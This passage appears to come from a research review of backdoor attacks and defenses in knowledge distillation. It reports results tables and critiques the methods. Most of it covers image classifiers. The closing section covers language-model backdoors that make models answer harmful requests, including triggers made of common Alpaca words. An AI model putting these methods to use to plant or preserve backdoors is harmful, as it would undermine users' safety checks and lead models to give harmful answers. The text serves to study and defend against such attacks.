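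When the inputs are patches cut from a photograph, there is no generator to adjust, so the defense changes the student's loss. If the answer for a patch stays the same after shuffling, that patch counts only 1/α as much as the others. Hong and colleagues kept such patches because a smaller dataset could lead to overfitting.

Some shuffles don't expose the backdoor, and the user has no triggered images to test them on. Hong and colleagues therefore first run an undefended distillation, save some of its images and score them. They accept a shuffle if at least 2% of the scores lie more than three standard deviations below the mean, compared with about 0.1% in a normal distribution. They try up to eight shuffles, and if none passes, they rely on Self-Retrospection. About 22% of shuffles passed in their tests. If the attempts are independent, all eight would fail about 14% of the time.

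They chose the 2% threshold by measuring detection on the BadNets grid and the Trojan watermark, two of the triggers in their main results, so it may suit other triggers less well. The check can also reject a good shuffle when too many images are suspicious. If 20% of the saved images form a group with similar low scores, the group lowers the mean and raises the standard deviation so much that its average is at most two standard deviations below the mean.

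### Self-Retrospection

Self-Retrospection looks for a single change δ, limited in size, that alters the student's answers as much as possible when added to many different images. It then trains the student to ignore that change:

min over weights, max over δ, of the average KL(q(x)‖q(x + δ))

Each round starts δ as random noise and strengthens it over about ten steps. The student's next update combines the usual distillation gradient with one that weakens the effect of δ. Hong and colleagues do this only at the end of training, for example in the last 800 batches of ZSKT.

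The method assumes that the backdoor is the easiest way to change the student's answers with one fixed δ. If an ordinary universal adversarial perturbation is stronger than the trigger, the search will find that perturbation instead and leave the backdoor in place.

### What the two parts achieve

The table shows the ten CIFAR-10 backdoors under ZSKT, with and without the defense.

| Trigger | ASR, no defense | ASR, ABD | Accuracy, no defense | Accuracy, ABD |
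|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, grid | 96.9% | 0.7% | 71.9% | 68.3% |
| Trojan square, 3×3 | 96.8% | 33.3% | 80.9% | 71.7% |
| Trojan watermark | 93.9% | 22.5% | 82.7% | 78.2% |
| Blended | 74.4% | 23.1% | 77.0% | 71.5% |
| Trojan square, 8×8 | 57.2% | 9.3% | 80.5% | 75.2% |
| BadNets, square | 37.8% | 1.9% | 80.8% | 77.9% |
| Label-consistent | 17.5% | 10.2% | 76.8% | 67.4% |
| Few-pixel pattern (ℓ₀) | 8.3% | 0.0% | 72.8% | 69.4% |
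| Faint pattern (ℓ₂) | 0.3% | 1.9% | 82.0% | 70.7% |
| SIG | 0.0% | 0.0% | 77.9% | 72.2% |

The defense weakened every backdoor that had clearly transferred, but three students still gave the target label to more than a fifth of the triggered images. Accuracy fell by six points on average. The largest loss, 11 points, was for the faint pattern, whose backdoor had not transferred. A user who doesn't know the trigger can't tell when the defense is unnecessary. With the deeper teacher, the defense raised the ASR of the BadNets grid from 4.6% to 10.7% while lowering accuracy by seven points.

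Hong and colleagues also tried each part separately, without checking that the shuffles were usable. They report two figures for undefended BadNets, and the one given here is the lower.

| Defense | BadNets grid ASR | Trojan watermark ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% | 93.9% |
| Shuffling Vaccine | 0.3% | 57.0% |
| Self-Retrospection | 76.2% | 44.1% |
| Both | 0.7% | 22.5% |

Under ZSKT, the BadNets backdoor seems to reach the student through generated images that activate it in the teacher. The Shuffling Vaccine result is good evidence for this, because only the generator's objective changed, yet the backdoor almost disappeared and accuracy fell by just 3.5 points. However, the new term in the objective may change all the images, so a different restriction on the generator might have worked too. Repeating the run with a shuffle known to miss the BadNets trigger would test this.

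The Trojan watermark result depended heavily on the shuffle. An unchecked shuffle left an ASR of 57.0%. With the deeper teacher, the Shuffling Vaccine reduced the watermark's ASR from 54.5% to 5.8% without Self-Retrospection. Self-Retrospection barely affected BadNets, which Hong and colleagues attribute to the trigger not being the strongest perturbation for that student.

ABD also worked with the other kinds of transfer data, reducing the Trojan watermark's ASR from 99.0% to 8.0% with CMI and from 100% to 21.8% with patches. But with patches, the student's accuracy fell from 82.3% to 62.3%. This may be because the suspicious patches also taught the student much of its ordinary task, or because Self-Retrospection damaged the student. There are no separate results for ABD's two parts on patches, so it is less clear here that the suspicious inputs carried the backdoor.

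### Filtering by robustness

*When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied backdoored teachers that learn more than the target label. They also learn to make their outputs and internal features for triggered images as different as possible from those for clean images. Triggered images then lie far from the boundaries between classes, so small changes to the images rarely alter the teacher's answer.

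Their filter, ATEsc, uses this robustness as the warning sign. It slightly perturbs each generated image in the direction most likely to change the teacher's answer. If the answer changes, the student trains on the original image as usual; otherwise, the filter removes the image. The full method also trains the student to disagree with the teacher on the removed images.

Hong, Chen and colleagues tested four triggers with three data-free distillation methods. Filtering alone left an ASR of at least 96% in 11 of the 12 combinations. Adding the disagreement term reduced the ASR to between 2.2% and 68.5%, but accuracy fell by another eight points on average. The results also varied widely between runs. With NAYER, the ASR for the BadNets grid averaged 68.5% with a standard deviation of 47 points, so the backdoor must have survived almost intact in some runs and nearly vanished in others.

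The inputs could still be harmful even though the filter failed. Hong, Chen and colleagues suggest that some generated images contain a weak trace of the trigger, enough to activate the backdoor but not enough to make the answer robust. Small differences in the teacher's soft labels on the remaining images could have the same effect, and the experiment can't separate these two explanations.

They tested the cause more cleanly in an experiment without a trigger. The teacher classified CIFAR-10 photographs normally but assigned all images of digits to a single class. A NAYER student assigned 97.9% of digits to that class. When they removed the loss that matches generated images to the teacher's batch normalization statistics, the figure dropped to 8.0%, while accuracy on photographs fell from 49.4% to 39.1%. With CMI, removing this loss lowered the digit figure from 76.1% to 14.7% and slightly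 raised accuracy on photographs. The statistics loss can therefore draw hidden behavior into the generated images, as the earlier example of a channel that responds only to triggers suggested. Backdoors can also transfer without this loss, as they do with ZSKT.

Hong, Chen and colleagues also ran ABD on their teachers, using CMI, and it failed to stop the backdoors from transferring. The Blended ASR was 99.8% with the Shuffling Vaccine and 98.1% with both parts of ABD. The SIG ASR stayed at 100%, although SIG had not transferred at all from the 2023 teacher under ZSKT. Perhaps the new training spreads the backdoor over so many features that shuffling disrupts backdoored and clean predictions equally.

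However, some of these students had learned very little. After both parts of ABD, the Blended student was only 16.4% accurate. With ten equally common classes, a student that always gives the target label is 10% accurate and has an ASR of 100%. The undefended CMI and NAYER students with BadNets triggers have exactly these figures. Their ASR is high because they have collapsed to the target label, so we can't tell from it whether they respond to the trigger.

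### Changing the features instead of the images

*Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) changes what the student copies and leaves the inputs unchanged. Its method, RobustKD, is for feature distillation, in which the student matches the teacher's internal activations. Chen, Zhao and colleagues found that these activations typically varied at least 30% more in backdoored models than in clean ones.

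RobustKD replaces the activations F at each distilled layer with

F′ = F + mA

where A is an adjustable array of the same shape and m sets its strength. Using some clean, labeled images, the method adjusts A to reduce the variance of F′ while keeping the teacher's answers correct. The student then learns to match F′.

The main tests of RobustKD use two attacks that can survive ordinary feature distillation on clean images. One forces certain neurons towards fixed values, and the other ties the trigger to intermediate features. For one pair of networks on CIFAR-100, ordinary feature distillation left attack success rates (ASRs) of 90.2% and 80.5%. RobustKD reduced them to 4.3% and 2.7%, and accuracy fell by two to four points. Across four datasets, the ASR after RobustKD was between 0.7% and 10.5%.

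Chen, Zhao and colleagues conclude that a student keeps more of the backdoor when its architecture is similar to the teacher's. In the attack on neurons, two students that shared either the teacher's depth or its width had ASRs of 13.3% and 10.9%, while two less similar students had ASRs of 3.3% and 4.3%. The other attack didn't show this pattern. Student size could explain the neuron results about as well as similarity does. The two smallest CIFAR-100 students, with fewer than a million weights, had ASRs of 3% to 4%. The four larger ones had ASRs of 8% to 13%, including one with a very different design from its teacher.

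It is also doubtful that high variance carries the backdoor. When the attacker added a loss that kept the variance low, RobustKD still reduced the ASR to between 12.9% and 19.4%, compared with 3.3% to 13.3% for the same four students under the standard attack. In another test, adjusting A only to keep the labels correct, without reducing the variance, left as little as 2% of the backdoor. The clean, labeled images may therefore account for much of the backdoor's removal.

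RobustKD's published procedure stops adjusting the features once both accuracy and ASR have settled, but a defender without the trigger can't measure ASR. According to the paper, the method's effectiveness also does not extend to distillation on output probabilities, which most of the other experiments use.

### A clean teacher with contaminated data

All these defenses treat the teacher as the source of the backdoor. In Ma's attack, the teacher is clean and the backdoor comes from the transfer data. Pasting a patch onto pictures of deer and labeling them "frog" doesn't work if the student learns only from the teacher's outputs, because a clean teacher still classifies them as deer. So the attacker first adds a small adversarial perturbation that makes the teacher classify the pictures as frogs, and then pastes on the patch. The attacker keeps only the images that the teacher still classifies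 as frogs.

The student learned only from the teacher's outputs, yet its ASR on CIFAR-10 was 99% when the attacker used a common method to make such perturbations. The test images were ordinary deer with the patch and no perturbation. A control student trained on clean data had an ASR of 3%, so the patch alone doesn't make a model classify deer as frogs. When the attacker poisoned only 10% of the deer images, about 1% of the training set, the ASR was still about 75%.

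The ASR depends on the kind of perturbation, and was only 24% and 6% with two other well-known methods. Ma suggests that the teacher's answers on those images were less stable, or that the student learned to respond to the perturbation instead of the patch.

The attack also worked on ten ImageNet classes, using generated pictures that resembled Chihuahuas but that the teacher classified as Egyptian cats. Students trained only on the teacher's outputs had ASRs of 90% to 94%. These rates need to be compared with the controls, because two of the three clean students already classified 19% and 22% of the patched Chihuahuas as Egyptian cats.

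This attack doesn't contradict the identical-outputs argument, because here the inputs give even the clean teacher's student a backdoor.

Checking the labels against the teacher's answers would not help, since the attacker has made them agree. The Shuffling Vaccine probably wouldn't help either, because a clean teacher has no backdoor channels to expose. Ma proposes rejecting images whose predicted label changes under small transformations, but does not test this. That filter would also conflict with ATEsc, which keeps only the images with fragile answers. A user who applied both, out of worry about both the teacher and the data, could end up with very few images.

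### Triggers that leave no unusual activation

The Shuffling Vaccine and ATEsc both assume that a backdoor makes the teacher's answer unusually stable. An attacker can avoid this stability by using a weak trigger. *BackWeak* (2025) reports that SCALE-UP, a detector that relies on the same kind of stability, could not distinguish the attack's triggered images from clean ones. Neither the Shuffling Vaccine nor ATEsc seems to have been tested on this attack, but both would probably have the same difficulty.

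Repairing the model worked better than detecting the trigger. *BackWeak* describes its backdoor as fragile when the defender fine-tunes a copy of the teacher on clean data and then aligns the teacher's internal features with the copy's. But this repair requires clean images, which users of data-free distillation don't have.

Other attackers build the trigger from patterns that are common in ordinary photographs. Lee and colleagues made one such backdoor from small image patches. On clean images, the four channels most important to the backdoor ranked around the 79th percentile, compared with the 20th for BadNets. A filter that looks for rarely used channels would be unlikely to find it.

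They also tried two standard detectors on their ResNet50 teachers. STRIP blends each input with other images and flags it if the model's answer stays the same, while Spectral looks for unusual internal features. The patch backdoor still had an ASR of 83.1% after STRIP and 99.2% after Spectral. But ordinary BadNets had ASRs of 95.0% and 83.3%, so the use of common patterns may not be why the detectors failed.

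Another defense removes the channels whose outputs can change most sharply when the input changes. It eliminated the patch backdoor without lowering accuracy. The channels a backdoor uses can therefore be active on clean images and still be unusually sensitive to changes in the input. A second version of the attack, which changes the broad patterns of brightness and color across the whole image, still had an ASR of 99.9% after the same defense.

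Filtering by class was more effective. On a subset of 50 ImageNet classes, Lee and colleagues removed every photograph of the target class from the transfer data. The student's ASR fell to zero, from 94.7% for the patch version and from nearly 100% for the other. However, a student that sees no examples of a class may rarely predict it, with or without a trigger. The user also has to guess which class to leave out.

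## Attacks designed to survive clean distillation

An attacker who expects users to distill a model can try to make the backdoored teacher's outputs on the transfer inputs differ from a clean teacher's, because the student learns nothing about the trigger if they match exactly. One way is to train the teacher so that the backdoor slightly changes its soft labels on ordinary images. Another is to choose a trigger condition that some ordinary images already meet. The attacker can instead choose a trigger that works on any model trained for the task. The student's ASR is then just as high, even though it didn't learn to respond to the trigger from the teacher.

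In all the attacks below, the attacker trains the teacher or poisons its training data, and the user distills on clean data that the attacker can't change.

### A trigger tuned against a stand-in student

Ge, Wang and colleagues published the first attack of this kind in 2021, in *Anti-Distillation Backdoor Attacks*. Their attacker doesn't know which student the user will train, so a second network stands in for it and learns to copy the teacher during the attack. The attacker adjusts the trigger to make both networks give the target label, and penalizes the trigger's size to keep it from becoming too visible.

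This search might simply find a universal adversarial perturbation. *BackWeak* raises this objection against several attacks on distillation and tests it with the control that most studies lack, applying each trigger to students distilled from clean teachers. The test uses a re-implementation of Ge and colleagues' attack because they had not released their code. The table compares this attack with *BackWeak*'s own, which uses a much weaker trigger. The teachers are ResNet-34s, and the students are MobileNets trained on soft labels and true labels. ImageNet-50 is a random selection of 50 ImageNet classes.

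| Attack and dataset | Control student ASR | Student ASR | Control student accuracy | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 95.6% | 91.6% | 90.3% | 80.3% |
| Ge and colleagues, ImageNet-50 | 0.8% | 62.0% | 76.3% | 52.0% |
| Weak trigger, CIFAR-10 | 3.7% | 97.5% | 90.3% | 89.8% |
| Weak trigger, ImageNet-50 | 2.5% | 81.4% | 76.3% | 75.7% |

On CIFAR-10, Ge and colleagues' trigger worked better on the control student than on the student of the backdoored teacher. An attack success rate (ASR) of 91.6% is therefore not evidence that a backdoor passed from teacher to student. Across three student architectures and three forms of distillation, the control students had ASRs between 85% and 97%.

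On ImageNet-50, the same trigger had no effect on the control students, so the teacher must have caused the student's high ASR. But this teacher classified only 27% of clean images correctly. Its ASR was 90%, but adding the trigger increased its use of the target label by only 18 percentage points, so it must already have given that label to roughly 70% of clean images. The student probably did the same for more than 40% of them, so most of its ASR reflects a general bias towards one class rather than a response to the trigger.

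The re-implementation may understate the original attack because it limited the trigger to about a third of the strength of the faintest one Ge and colleagues tried. A stronger trigger might have lowered accuracy on ImageNet-50 less, but it would probably also have fooled more of the control students.

*BackWeak* also reports that, on CIFAR-10, increasing the penalty on the trigger's size reduced the trigger's effect on a clean teacher from 85 points to 55 and the student's ASR from 92% to 76%. With the heaviest penalty, the trigger had no effect on the clean teacher and the student's ASR was 7%. The paper concludes that the attack depends on the trigger's own power to mislead rather than on the simulated distillation. The heaviest-penalty result is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the backdoored teacher's own ASR was only 8%, so the student had no working backdoor to inherit.

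### A backdoor that is dormant in the teacher

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Taught Well Learned Ill*, consider a platform that scans models for backdoors before publishing them. The attacker doesn't know which scanner the platform uses or how users will distill the model. The attacker wants a teacher that answers correctly with or without the trigger, but whose students give the target label when the trigger is present.

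The SCAR attack begins with a search for a faint, fixed pattern that makes both a clean teacher and its clean student give the target label. The attacker then trains a new teacher to classify images correctly with or without this pattern. The training also aims for a stand-in student, distilled from that teacher, to classify clean images correctly but give the target label when the pattern is present. The stand-in trains only on clean images, so the attacker can influence it only through the teacher's outputs. The attacker therefore has to keep distilling new stand-ins and estimating how a small change to the teacher would alter the result, which takes a lot of computation. *BackWeak* reports a time of 20.75 hours on a high-end graphics card for one CIFAR-10 teacher.

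On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 teacher had an attack success rate (ASR) of 1.5%, while its MobileNet and ShuffleNet students had ASRs above 98%. Students using a small vision transformer, a very different architecture, had ASRs of 77% to 90%. On 50 ImageNet classes, the teacher's ASR was 2.1% and the students' ranged from 53% to 92%. The teacher's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 92.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 70.1% to 64.3% on the ImageNet classes.

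Chen, Li and colleagues report that their teachers evaded every scanner they tried, but they count a scanner as failing if it identifies the wrong target class. Neural Cleanse, which looks for classes that an unusually small change to the input can produce, found nothing in two of the three teachers and flagged two classes that were not the target in the third. Another scanner flagged a wrong class in two of the three. A platform that rejects any flagged model would have rejected the flagged teachers, although it might also reject many clean models.

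The objection about universal perturbations applies here more directly than to Ge and colleagues' attack, because the attacker starts from a pattern that already fools clean models. The attacker then trains the teacher to resist it. If little of this resistance shows in the teacher's answers on clean images, its student will be about as vulnerable as a student of a clean teacher, as expected from the identical-outputs argument. Even if distillation removed everything the attacker trained into the teacher, as the user hopes, the ASR would still be high.

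Chen, Li and colleagues largely accept this account in an appendix. They compare their pattern to a universal perturbation aimed at one class, and write that any accurate model of the same data is likely to be vulnerable to it. When they used a plain white patch instead, the student's ASR fell to between 1% and 2%. In their tables, they report an ASR of exactly 0 for unattacked models but don't specify which trigger they used. It is very unlikely to have been the attack's own pattern, because they had selected that pattern for its effect on unattacked models.

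However, the pattern doesn't explain the whole result. In one test, they left out the stand-in and only trained the teacher to resist the pattern. With soft-label distillation, the three students' ASRs fell from 99.9%, 99.0% and 86.3% to 82.9%, 51.6% and 31.4%. Apparently some of the teacher's resistance passed to the students, and training with the stand-in prevented this. Training with the stand-in may also have added a real backdoor. Measuring the pattern's ASR on ordinary clean students would help separate these effects.

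*BackWeak* doesn't resolve this, because it tests only the simplified attack, which omits the stand-in. The students' ASR exceeded 50% only when the pattern was strong enough to raise a clean teacher's use of the target label by 88 points. With a trigger that barely affected clean models, the students' ASR was about 2%. This is good evidence that the simplified attack works by hiding a universal perturbation, but the full attack could do something more.

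### A weak trigger and a slow change to the teacher

The attack in *BackWeak* is meant to rule out this explanation. The paper calls a trigger weak if adding it makes a clean model predict the target label at most about 10 percentage points more often. The attacker knows nothing about the student or the distillation method, and uses different training images from the user's, though both sets come from the same source.

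The attacker first trains a clean teacher and finds a faint pattern that nudges its answers towards the target label without changing many of them. The attacker then fine-tunes the teacher to respond to this pattern, at about a hundredth of the original learning rate. Neither step uses a stand-in student.

The control students in the table gave the target label to only 2.5% and 3.7% of triggered images, so the trigger alone can't explain ASRs of 81% and 97%. The students also couldn't have copied the teacher's weights, because their architectures were different. This makes the attack the clearest evidence that a backdoor can pass to a student through the teacher's answers on clean photographs. On CIFAR-10, eight of the nine combinations of student and distillation method had ASRs of 89% or more, and the ninth, which used a ShuffleNet student, had 61%. ASRs on ImageNet-50 ranged from 70% to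 99%.

The learning rate accounted for most of the difference. The teachers below had the same trigger, and their students trained on the same clean CIFAR-10 images.

| Learning rate for the backdoor | Teacher ASR | Teacher accuracy | Student ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 91.2% | 3.6% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 89.5% | 33.5% |
| 0.0001 | 99.9% | 87.2% | 97.4% |

With the fastest training, the student responded to the trigger no more than a control did. According to the paper, large steps teach the network a narrow response to the trigger without changing its other behavior, while small steps gradually alter features that the network also uses for clean images. After slow training, the teacher's soft labels on clean images would therefore carry traces of the backdoor, which could add up in the student as they do in the simplified linear-layer example. The drop in the teacher's accuracy fits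 this explanation because it shows that slow training changed more of the teacher's answers on clean images. A direct test would compare the teachers' soft labels on the transfer images.

The distillation settings provide further evidence. At a temperature of 1 the student's ASR was 21%, but at temperatures of 3 and above it was at least 96%. A high temperature enlarges the small differences between unlikely classes in the soft labels. In the earlier example, the teacher's logits were 6 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for truck. If backdoor training raised the truck logit to 1, the probability of "truck" would rise from 0.2% to 0.7% at a temperature of 1, and from 14.0% to 17.3% at a temperature of 4. The student's ASR also rose with the weight of the soft labels in the loss, from 18.5% at a weight of 0.1 to 99.5% at 0.9. True labels therefore offer some protection, but only when they have much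 more weight than the soft labels.

These results contradict the claim by Lee and colleagues that a backdoor transfers only if its trigger occurs naturally in the student's data. The trigger was equally rare in the transfer images at every learning rate, but the student's ASR ranged from 4% to 97%. However, the slowly trained teacher may have learned a broader rule that more of the clean images happened to satisfy.

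Even a plain white square of 5×5 pixels worked. It raised a clean teacher's use of the target label by less than 1 point, yet after slow fine-tuning the students had ASRs of 75% to 91%. The square looks much like the BadNets patches that disappeared in other experiments on clean images, so a trigger's appearance is a poor predictor of whether it will survive. The result with the optimized pattern is still the better test of the support argument, because photographs with white backgrounds may already contain white squares.

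Even a weak trigger can exploit a vulnerability that clean models share. On ImageNet-50, loosening the limits on the trigger pattern raised its attack success rate from 7% to 22% on a clean teacher and from 43% to 89% on the backdoored teacher's student. The backdoor probably amplifies an existing tendency as well as adding a new one.

The backdoored teachers were 2 to 3 points less accurate than clean ones, although their students lost less than a point in the comparisons above. Repairing the ResNet-34 teacher with neural attention distillation reduced its ASR from 99.97% to 5.8%, but also lowered its accuracy from 88.0% to 70.7%. A student distilled from the repaired teacher recovered most of that loss, with 85.7% accuracy and an ASR of 3.3%, about the same as a control student's. So a user with clean, labeled data can do better by repairing the teacher before distillation than by relying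 on distillation alone.

### Contrast as a trigger

Instead of changing the teacher's answers on all sorts of images, an attacker can use a property that some clean images have already. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *INK*, use contrast. They convert an image to grayscale and calculate the variance of its n pixel values g:

S(x) = Σ (g − mean)² / (n − 1)

An image satisfies the trigger condition if its contrast, S(x), is above a threshold. The attacker can activate the backdoor with any other image by raising its contrast above that threshold.

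This attacker has less power than the others. The user trains a teacher on a large dataset from an untrusted source, then distills it on a smaller, trusted one. The attacker can alter part of the untrusted data but has no access to the teacher's training or the distillation. In one version, the attacker relabels the 1% of images with the highest contrast. In another, the attacker leaves the labels correct. Some images in the target class are distorted as in the label-consistent attack and then given higher contrast, while the attacker lowers the contrast of high-contrast images in other classes.

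The trusted data also contain high-contrast images. The teacher gives many of them the target label, and the student learns from those labels to associate high contrast with the target class.

The relabeling version had ASRs between 99.0% and 99.8% in CIFAR-10 students, and between 85.3% and 100% in students that classified traffic signs. The version with correct labels had ASRs between 94.3% and 98.8% across both tasks. Students of teachers with any of four other backdoors had ASRs of at most 3.5%. The attack barely lowered the CIFAR-10 teacher's accuracy.

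Liu, Yi and colleagues don't report how a clean model or a control student responds to the higher contrast. In the relabeling version, a universal perturbation is still unlikely to explain the result, because the attacker never tunes the contrast change against a model, and such a change is very unlikely to make a clean network assign 99% of images to one class chosen in advance. A control would help measure how many of the errors come from the distortion itself.

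They also offer a proof that the backdoor will survive a change of dataset, arguing that contrast has nearly the same distribution everywhere. The proof treats an image's pixels as independent draws from one normal distribution. For a 32×32 image, this would make the standard deviation of S(x) only about 4% of its mean, so almost all images would have nearly the same contrast. Real photographs vary far more. The experiments are better evidence, but the other dataset they used, CINIC-10, includes the CIFAR-10 images along with pictures from ImageNet.

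One countermeasure is to remove images with extreme contrast from the data. Liu, Yi and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that an attacker could use a different statistic or a combination of several, so the user wouldn't know which images to remove.

### Relabeling images that share a pattern

Lee and colleagues automate the choice of a natural trigger. Their attacker, who fully controls the teacher's training, searches clean images for a pattern that many of the images share. One version of the attack compares a small square in the bottom right corner of each image. The other compares each image's lowest spatial frequencies, which describe its broad arrangement of light and color.

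Let φ(x) be the part of image x under comparison. The search looks for an example p* with many close neighbors. More precisely, it chooses the p* for which the smallest distance t covers a given share ρ of the images. The rule is then

R(x) = 1 if the distance from φ(x) to p* is less than t, and 0 otherwise

The attacker gives the target label to every training image that satisfies the rule and leaves the pixels unchanged. The main experiments use a ρ of 5% for the corner patch and 3% for the frequency pattern. On ImageNet, which has nearly 1.3 million training images, this is roughly 64,000 and 38,000 relabeled images, respectively. To activate the backdoor, the attacker replaces the corresponding part of a new image with p*. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2026) uses a similar idea for language models, building triggers from common words.

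The figures in brackets are the accuracies of unattacked models.

| Version | Networks | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy | Student ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner patch | ResNet50 to ResNet18 | 73.1% (76.7%) | 68.5% (70.5%) | 96.23% |
| Corner patch | ResNet18 to half-width ResNet18 | 67.2% (69.8%) | 59.4% (61.9%) | 94.83% |
| Frequency | ResNet50 to ResNet18 | 74.6% (76.7%) | 70.1% (70.5%) | 96.65% |
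| Frequency | ResNet18 to half-width ResNet18 | 68.2% (69.8%) | 60.6% (61.9%) | 98.96% |

Every teacher had an ASR above 99.9%. The paper's text gives student ASR as above 96% for both pairs of networks, but the corner patch reached only 94.83% in the smaller pair. None of the ordinary backdoors exceeded 1% in the same students.

The backdoor also passed to students with other architectures. When the teacher was a ResNet50, an EfficientNetV2 student had an ASR of 89.9% with the patch and 84.6% with the frequency pattern. A DeiT-Tiny student, a small vision transformer, had ASRs of 88.4% and 96.2%. The transformer's training mixed and distorted the images heavily, so the backdoor can transfer even when the student's training images are heavily altered.

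Lee and colleagues do not report ASR for control students, so the objection about universal perturbations applies here as well. They respond to it with a test of blur and image compression. An ordinary universal perturbation fell from an ASR of 82.9% to 12.9% under moderate blur and to 0.2% under heavy compression, while both of their triggers stayed above 99%. But these figures match the teachers' results, not the students'. Blur also mainly removes fine detail, so a trigger made of broad light and color would survive it in any model, with or without a backdoor.

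The objection is weaker for the corner patch because, as noted earlier, lowering the weight of the soft labels cut the student's ASR by almost half. If the patch fooled every network of this kind, the teacher's influence shouldn't matter so much. This argument doesn't apply to the frequency pattern, whose ASR stayed above 93% at the same weights. The frequency pattern also replaces much of the image's overall appearance, which makes a control student especially important.

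The channel analysis supports the proposed mechanism only loosely. The corner patch fits the support argument, but the frequency pattern's four most important channels ranked around the 28th percentile on clean images, not far above the 21st for the Blended trigger. The gap is wider with eight channels, at the 52nd percentile versus the 22nd. A low rank on this measure therefore doesn't mean a backdoor will disappear.

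### Distilling these teachers on other images

If the student learns from images that satisfy the rule, the backdoor should depend on how many of them the transfer data contain. Lee and colleagues tested this by distilling the same kind of poisoned teacher on four other datasets, including COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and a set of synthetic OpenGL images.

| Transfer data | Accuracy, patch | ASR, patch | Accuracy, frequency | ASR, frequency |
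|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | not given | 100% | not given | 100% |
| OpenGL images | 15.5% | 94.8% | 15.1% | 100% |
| 50 ImageNet classes, with the target | 85.6% | 94.7% | 87.6% | 99.96% |
| The same without the target class | 88.6% | 0% | 88.4% | 0% |

A student with 15% accuracy is of little use, so the OpenGL result is weak evidence about practical risk. Its ASR is also hard to interpret, because a student with such low accuracy could give the target label to most clean images, and part of the ASR would then come from that bias. The COCO students might have the same problem, but we can't tell without their accuracy. Lee and colleagues don't report how many COCO or OpenGL images satisfy the rule, or how ordinary backdoors perform on these data. The comparison with ordinary backdoors matters because they have passed to students through unrelated images in other experiments, such as those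 with patches cut from a single photograph.

The zeros in the last row are hard to reconcile with the theory, even though they look like strong support for it. Removing photographs of the target class leaves the pattern in photographs of other classes. Lee and colleagues report that images with the patch pattern are spread fairly evenly over the classes. The teacher should still give many of the remaining patterned images the target label, and the student should still learn the rule.

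A simpler explanation is that the student had no output for the target class, or that the experimenters ignored that output during distillation. Its ASR would then be zero whatever it had learned. The paper doesn't say whether the student kept the output. The accuracies would fit this explanation, because without the target class they return almost exactly to the 88.7% of an unattacked student trained on all 50 classes. A student that can't give the target label has to give images with the pattern some other label, often the correct one. Repeating the test with that output kept would show whether removing the class blocks the backdoor.

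### Defenses and warning signs

Fine-tuning a ResNet50 teacher on 1% of the clean data reduced the patch backdoor's ASR to 35.2%, and fine-pruning reduced it to 43.6%, but the frequency backdoor's ASR stayed above 99% after either defense. In a ResNet18 teacher, fine-tuning cut the frequency backdoor's ASR to 3.0%, but accuracy fell to 54.7%. Lee and colleagues found that images with the frequency pattern are concentrated in certain classes, and suggest that a defense can't easily remove the backdoor without harming features the network needs for those classes.

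The poisoned teachers' lower accuracy is a possible warning sign. It results from the method, because a backdoor that operates on clean images causes mistakes on clean images. If the ResNet50 teacher misclassifies the 5% of images with the patch pattern, it should lose about 5% of a clean model's 76.7% accuracy, or 3.8 points. The actual loss was 3.6 points. The same calculation gives 2.3 points for the frequency pattern, and the actual loss was 2.1.

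A user might not notice such a gap or might blame it on ordinary differences in training. The faint-reflection backdoor, which didn't survive distillation, lowered a ResNet18 teacher's accuracy by 1.6 points, as much as the frequency pattern did. Counting how often the teacher predicts each class on clean images should be more revealing. Each ImageNet class makes up about 0.1% of a balanced test set, but a teacher that has learned one of these rules should give the target label to roughly 3% to 5% of images. Lee and colleagues don't report this count. The check would be less useful with few classes and a rarer pattern. For the contrast trigger on CIFAR-10, relabeling 1% of the images would raise the target's share only from 10% to about 11%.

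## Language models distilled on trigger-free text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To distill one, a developer usually collects prompts and has the teacher write responses to them. The student can then train on the text alone or learn to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token at every point in the response.

The transfer data now depend on the teacher, because each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next one. The identical-outputs argument still holds if a backdoored teacher and a clean one give the same next-token probabilities after every trigger-free prompt and partial response. The two teachers are then equally likely to write any given text.

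### Rare triggers and common words

*Pay Attention to the Triggers* begins with six existing backdoors in 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. Each backdoor makes the model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The students started as clean Llama 2 chat models of the same size and learned to match the teachers' token probabilities on Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions. Another language model then judged how often each student gave harmful answers to 300 harmful requests.

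| Trigger | Teacher ASR | Student ASR | Student without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| "BadMagic" | 23.3% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| One of "BadMagic", "OpenAI" and "2024" | 10.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| All three together | 36.7% | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| "Current year: 2024" | 21.0% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| "Discussing OpenAI" | 19.3% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| "SUDO" | 93.3% | 2.0% | 1.3% |

The trigger never raised a student's rate of harmful answers by more than three points, or nine requests out of 300. However, five of the six teachers responded to their own triggers less than 40% of the time, so their students had little backdoor behavior to learn. The only strong test is the "SUDO" backdoor, which almost disappeared after distillation.

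These triggers are rare or absent in Alpaca. The paper's own attack uses a trigger made of several words that are each common in the transfer data but seldom appear together. For Alpaca the words were "following", "given" and "sentence", which each appear in thousands of instructions but appear together in only 128. According to the paper, each word alone makes the teacher slightly more likely to produce the attacker's chosen behavior. The change is too small to show in most of the teacher's responses, but a student trained to match the teacher's probabilities learns it from thousands of examples. Natural-pattern triggers in images also rely on common features, but in that case the teacher visibly mislabels the images that contain them.

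The researchers tried this with two behaviors, answering harmful requests and answering in French. Students again trained on the teacher's probabilities on the Alpaca dataset. Figures in brackets are the rates without the trigger.

| Teacher and student | Harmful, teacher | Harmful, student | French, teacher | French, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B to Llama 3.2 3B | 99.0% | 23.9% (1.9%) | 92.1% | 62.8% (1.9%) |
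| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | 96.3% | 25.3% (5.1%) | 89.8% | 62.8% (1.9%) |
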